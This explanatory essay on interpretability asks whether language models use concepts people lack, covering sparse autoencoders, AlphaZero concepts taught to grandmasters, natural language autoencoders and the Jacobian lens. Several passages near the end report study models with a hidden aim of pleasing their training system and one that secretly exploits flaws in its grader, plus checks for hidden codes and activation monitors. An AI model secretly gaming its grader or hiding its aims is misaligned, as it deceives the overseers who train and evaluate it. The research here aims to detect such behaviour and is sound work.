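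## Could networks use concepts that people lack?

Researchers could explain the permutation networks because mathematicians had already worked out the theory of cosets and matrix representations. Without that theory, researchers would still have found neurons that take only five values, and could have switched them off and measured how much worse the network performed, but they would not have known what the values meant. Language models might also contain distinctions that nobody yet has a theory or words for. Pierucci and colleagues call these xeno-representations.

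A xeno-representation is a distinction that a model uses and that no human concept adequately captures. A model can have unusual abilities or produce surprising ideas without one. For example, a chess program may find moves that no person would have considered, for reasons that people can follow once someone explains them.

### Selection by nameability

Most features researchers report have familiar names, such as refusal, sentiment or French text. Pierucci and colleagues find this odd, because a network could organise information in a vast number of other ways. They compare it to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why nobody has seen aliens in such a large universe. They answer that researchers mostly search for what they can already name. A probe needs labels that a person has chosen. Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, but researchers usually judge their latents by whether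 someone can describe them.

Suppose an autoencoder finds 10,000 latents and researchers keep those whose labels score well. If 90% of the latents for familiar concepts pass, but only 10% of those for unfamiliar ones, the results would be:

| Familiar share of all latents | Latents kept | Familiar share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7,400 | 97% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 90% |
| 20% | 2,600 | 69% |

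The latents that passed would, alone, show mostly familiar concepts in all three cases. The number of rejected latents is more informative, but a latent can also be rejected because it is noise or because the label writer saw unhelpful examples. Unfamiliar latents that pass would also have familiar names, because the labelling procedure always returns a name.

So a long list of familiar features is weak evidence that a network contains little else. It isn't evidence that unfamiliar concepts exist, either.

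### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that some properties of activations have no finite description. Any set of activations defines a property, that of belonging to the set. If activations can take infinitely many values, a theorem by Georg Cantor implies that no numbered list, even an infinite one, can include all these sets. Such a list can include every finite description, starting with the shortest, so there are more properties than descriptions.

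The mathematics is correct, but it also applies to a mercury thermometer. The mercury can stand at infinitely many heights, so most sets of heights have no finite description, but this doesn't help explain how the thermometer works. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a trained model doesn't use most of the properties they count, and that only experiments can show which ones it does use.

They also point out that real networks have a finite number of states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. A system with N states has 2ᴺ properties. Ten on-off units, for example, have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. Anyone could describe one of these properties by listing the states that have it, but most of them have no description much shorter than the list.

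A bigger problem is that a finite description may not be understandable. "States in which latent 4,217 is above 3" is a finite description, even if nobody knows what latent 4,217 responds to. Any distinction a real network computes also has a finite description, consisting of the network's weights and the rules for using them. A network therefore can't use a property indescribable in Cantor's sense. It could use one whose shortest description is too long for a person to take in, but the counting argument doesn't show how often that happens.

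Pierucci and colleagues also give more intuitive examples, such as the point in a model's activation space halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, for which people have no concept. But any two vectors have a midpoint, even in a network with random weights. Pierucci and colleagues agree that such a point matters only if the model uses it. The weekday experiments suggest that it might not, since activations from ordinary text rarely fell in the gaps between days, even though the days are closely related.

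### Locating without interpreting

The more useful part of their argument is that researchers can know where a representation is, when it is active and what happens when they change it, without knowing what it represents. Smell is a partial example. A neural network that learned to arrange molecules by odour produced a map that also predicts how the smell receptors of distantly related animals respond. Researchers could use the distances on this map without having a word for each of its dimensions.

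Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for a candidate xeno-representation:

1. Researchers can find it again across a defined set of contexts.
2. Changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour.
3. Attempts to describe it give weak or unstable results, although the representation itself is stable.

They recommend comparing the effects of changing the representation with those of random changes of the same size, and testing on new data after the initial search. The effect doesn't have to be a familiar kind of behaviour. For example, the change might make it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a".

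The first two criteria are ordinary tests of repetition and intervention. The third is harder to interpret, because people may fail to describe a feature only because they haven't thought of the right concept. In Othello-GPT, a direction for "mine" would have seemed to alternate between representing black and white until someone thought of the right label. This is a version of Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives, and no experiment can show that nobody will ever find a good description.

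A candidate alien concept could also be an artifact of the autoencoder. A latent that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short" could meet all three criteria because the sparsity penalty gives it a strange boundary. Before calling a latent alien, researchers would need to check whether a different type of autoencoder describes the same activations in simpler terms.

Pierucci and colleagues present a way to search for xeno-representations and leave open whether any exist. Even an uninterpreted representation could be useful for safety. If activity along some direction reliably preceded harmful actions, a monitor could raise an alarm without anyone knowing what the direction meant.

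### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The chess program AlphaZero is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts because it learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted candidate concepts from it and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 Elo points stronger than the other, a large gap at AlphaZero's level of play, and both came from late in its training, so these positions were likely to involve something that the program had learned late. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers recorded its activations along the continuation it preferred and along worse ones, then searched for a sparse vector v that satisfied:

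v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is an activation from the preferred continuation and z⁻ is the corresponding activation from a worse one. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality reverses. The vector represents something that the preferred plan increases, or avoids increasing, compared with the alternatives. Like a linear probe, this method can only find concepts that AlphaZero stores as directions.

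Many of the resulting vectors represented known ideas or applied to only one position. To filter them, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions exemplifying a concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the results with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They kept only the concepts that could be taught this way, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

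They then tested for novelty by running 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network. In the layer they used, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for human games. They kept a concept if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2% passed both tests.

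This measure of novelty is indirect because it compares the positions that arise in games, and players may understand an idea but avoid it or seldom get to use it.

The grandmasters were among the strongest players in the world, and three of them had ratings between 2700 and 2800. In the first round, each player tried to find the best moves in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same positions. In the last round, they tried new positions for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

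| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player saw 12 or 16 positions per round, so these percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. The fourth player improved by one position.

In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop from a square where it couldn't stay. This provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and AlphaZero then retreated the bishop to a square it could have reached directly. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen later. A grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the second square, and afterwards called AlphaZero's move "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four positions for that concept before the lesson, but two of four new ones after it. Teaching a different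 concept failed with one player, who found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new position afterwards.

The study is encouraging, but some of the improvement may have had other causes. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the positions varied in difficulty, so the last round may have been easier. The players may also have become better at guessing AlphaZero's style in general. A stricter test would teach some grandmasters from random AlphaZero games, as the researchers did with the student network.

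The concepts were also partly familiar to chess players, who already provoke pawn moves and sacrifice queens. AlphaZero combined these ideas in a way the grandmaster hadn't considered. Schut and colleagues found links between the concept vectors and known ideas such as gaining space. Because they had kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, the grandmasters' success doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

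### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for machine concepts, as chess players did with "fork" and "pin". People can use a word to refer to an idea without explaining it each time, and can combine it with other words. A new word should be specific enough to be informative and general enough to use in many situations.

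Hewitt and colleagues also think new words would reduce confirmation bias. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked the sentiment of reviews, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the network's category probably differs from the human one. The subscript would also help with labels such as "deception", although people could easily start ignoring it.

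In one demonstration, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word as a vector, so they could learn a vector for each new word from examples of preferred responses, without changing the model's weights. Two of the words expressed human requests, one for answers of a certain length and one for more varied answers. A third represented the model's own concept of a good response, and using it in prompts helped the researchers see what sort of response fit that concept.

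Only the third word comes close to naming an unfamiliar concept, and even there the procedure doesn't show that the model had a single concept before the researchers trained the word. Chemists had a word for caloric, which turned out not to exist, and training could probably produce a vector for many arbitrary sets of preferences. Researchers would still need to show that the model uses the same representation when the new word isn't in the prompt.

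Hewitt and colleagues also concede that existing words may be able to describe any machine concept at enough length. They reply that this would be as inconvenient as describing a house every time instead of saying "house". That is a good reason to invent words, but it implies that the existing vocabulary is cumbersome rather than inadequate. Xeno-representations would have to be impossible to describe in existing words, even at length.

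### Turning activations into sentences

Longer descriptions are now easier to produce. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaces a fixed dictionary of latents with text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, reads the paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first model for writing text that lets the second rebuild the activation more accurately. The researchers measure success with:

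Variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The versions in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Copies of the original model produced nonsense at first because they had never received a later layer's activation as a word. The researchers therefore first trained them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4 before the main training began. In early experiments without this step, some runs produced garbled text even though reconstruction improved. The readable English therefore depends partly on this preparation, and the same information could have taken a form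 that nobody could read.

The researchers tested whether the text contained a hidden code by shuffling its points, paraphrasing it and translating it into French. These changes reduced the score only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

That meaning can be wrong. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the first model might name a source that the passage doesn't mention. Its general themes were more reliable than its details, and claims it repeated for several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

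A high score also doesn't show that the words describe everything in the activation. The second model is a copy of the original, so it may compute an unfamiliar feature when it processes a description of the text. Suppose the original model has a feature that is active on royal chronicles and on certain legal documents, for a reason nobody understands. The first model writes "a Korean royal chronicle", and those words activate the same feature in the second model, which then rebuilds the activation correctly even though the description doesn't mention the feature.

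The remaining 20% to 40% of the variance could contain unfamiliar concepts, noise or details that didn't fit into the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. Researchers could look for features in what the second model fails to rebuild, and check whether those features recur and affect behaviour.

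Natural language autoencoders depend less than probes on the researcher's choice of question. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers might not have thought to train a probe for this. The descriptions led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. But the concept of a native Russian speaker is familiar, and the method can express an unfamiliar concept only in familiar words.

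### Words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), depends even more directly on vocabulary. It lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. To build it, researchers measure how a small change in each number of an activation would change the numbers in the final layer. They average these effects over 1,000 texts to get a table J for each layer. For an activation h, the lens then computes:

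Word scores = W × norm(Jh)

Here W is the table the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" had the highest score in several layers.

The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text, but it could also hide some features. If a feature raises the score for "yes" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero. The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

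The researchers tested whether the word vectors affect the model's answers by swapping them. When the model had silently chosen soccer as its sport, replacing the soccer vector with the rugby vector made it answer "Rugby". They also took vectors for whole concepts and split each into a part made of a few word vectors and a remainder. The word part contained only 6% or 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

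Across whole activations, the word part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Even familiar concepts had most of their variance outside the word part, so the remaining 90% or more can't be assumed to represent alien concepts. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the question asked about time. The model used the past tense in both cases, so it can use a familiar property without the property's name appearing in the lens.

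The Jacobian lens may not work equally well on all models. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an older method, the logit lens, which applies W without the correction J, did better at every layer of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. But GPT-2 is much smaller than the Claude models. In one Claude model with a hidden aim of pleasing its training system, the Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" where the logit lens showed neither.

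### The case for understandable concepts

There is good reason to expect a language model to learn human concepts, because it is trained to predict what people write, and people mostly write about things they have words for. Later training on human instructions and preferences strengthens this tendency. This argument from training is stronger than one based on the long list of named features, because it doesn't depend on which latents researchers kept.

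But text also contains patterns that its writers never noticed. A model could learn that a certain rhythm of pronouns tends to precede a certain kind of argument, and use this to predict the next word. Someone could probably describe that pattern after enough study. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between models' concepts and people's to widen as models surpass people, since people can't already have the concepts behind abilities they lack.

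Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, or, in a weaker form, most of it. They call this explanatory optimism. People might need a long time, good explanations and memory aids. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, and they leave it to others to define the class of systems and what "most" would mean.

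Explanatory optimism has been compared to computing, where one general-purpose machine can simulate any other. But simulating a system isn't enough to understand it. With enough paper and time, a person could calculate every step of a language model by hand without learning why it produced a particular word. Understanding requires a description short enough for a person to grasp, and some networks may not have one for everything they do.

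Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability would face insurmountable obstacles if even the weak form were false. That seems too pessimistic for some practical uses, since researchers could still locate a representation, measure its effects and monitor it. But they would have much more trouble predicting its effects in a new situation.

The main advantage of a sparse autoencoder over a probe is that it can find something nobody had thought to label, such as the shape for measurement uncertainty that turned up in Llama. When researchers already have a concept and labelled examples, a probe usually works better than the autoencoder's best single latent, as it did for facts about the board in the chess network.

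An autoencoder can miss important concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to investigate a model that secretly exploited known flaws in the system that graded its answers. The autoencoder had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Agents using natural language autoencoders could identify that idea even without access to the training data. The idea was unfamiliar to the investigators but easy to express in English, so the case shows only that the autoencoder's list of concepts was incomplete.

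To find concepts that are harder to express, researchers would do better to start with latents that reappear across methods and affect behaviour but have poor labels. Filtering first by automated interpretability scores would remove most of these latents.
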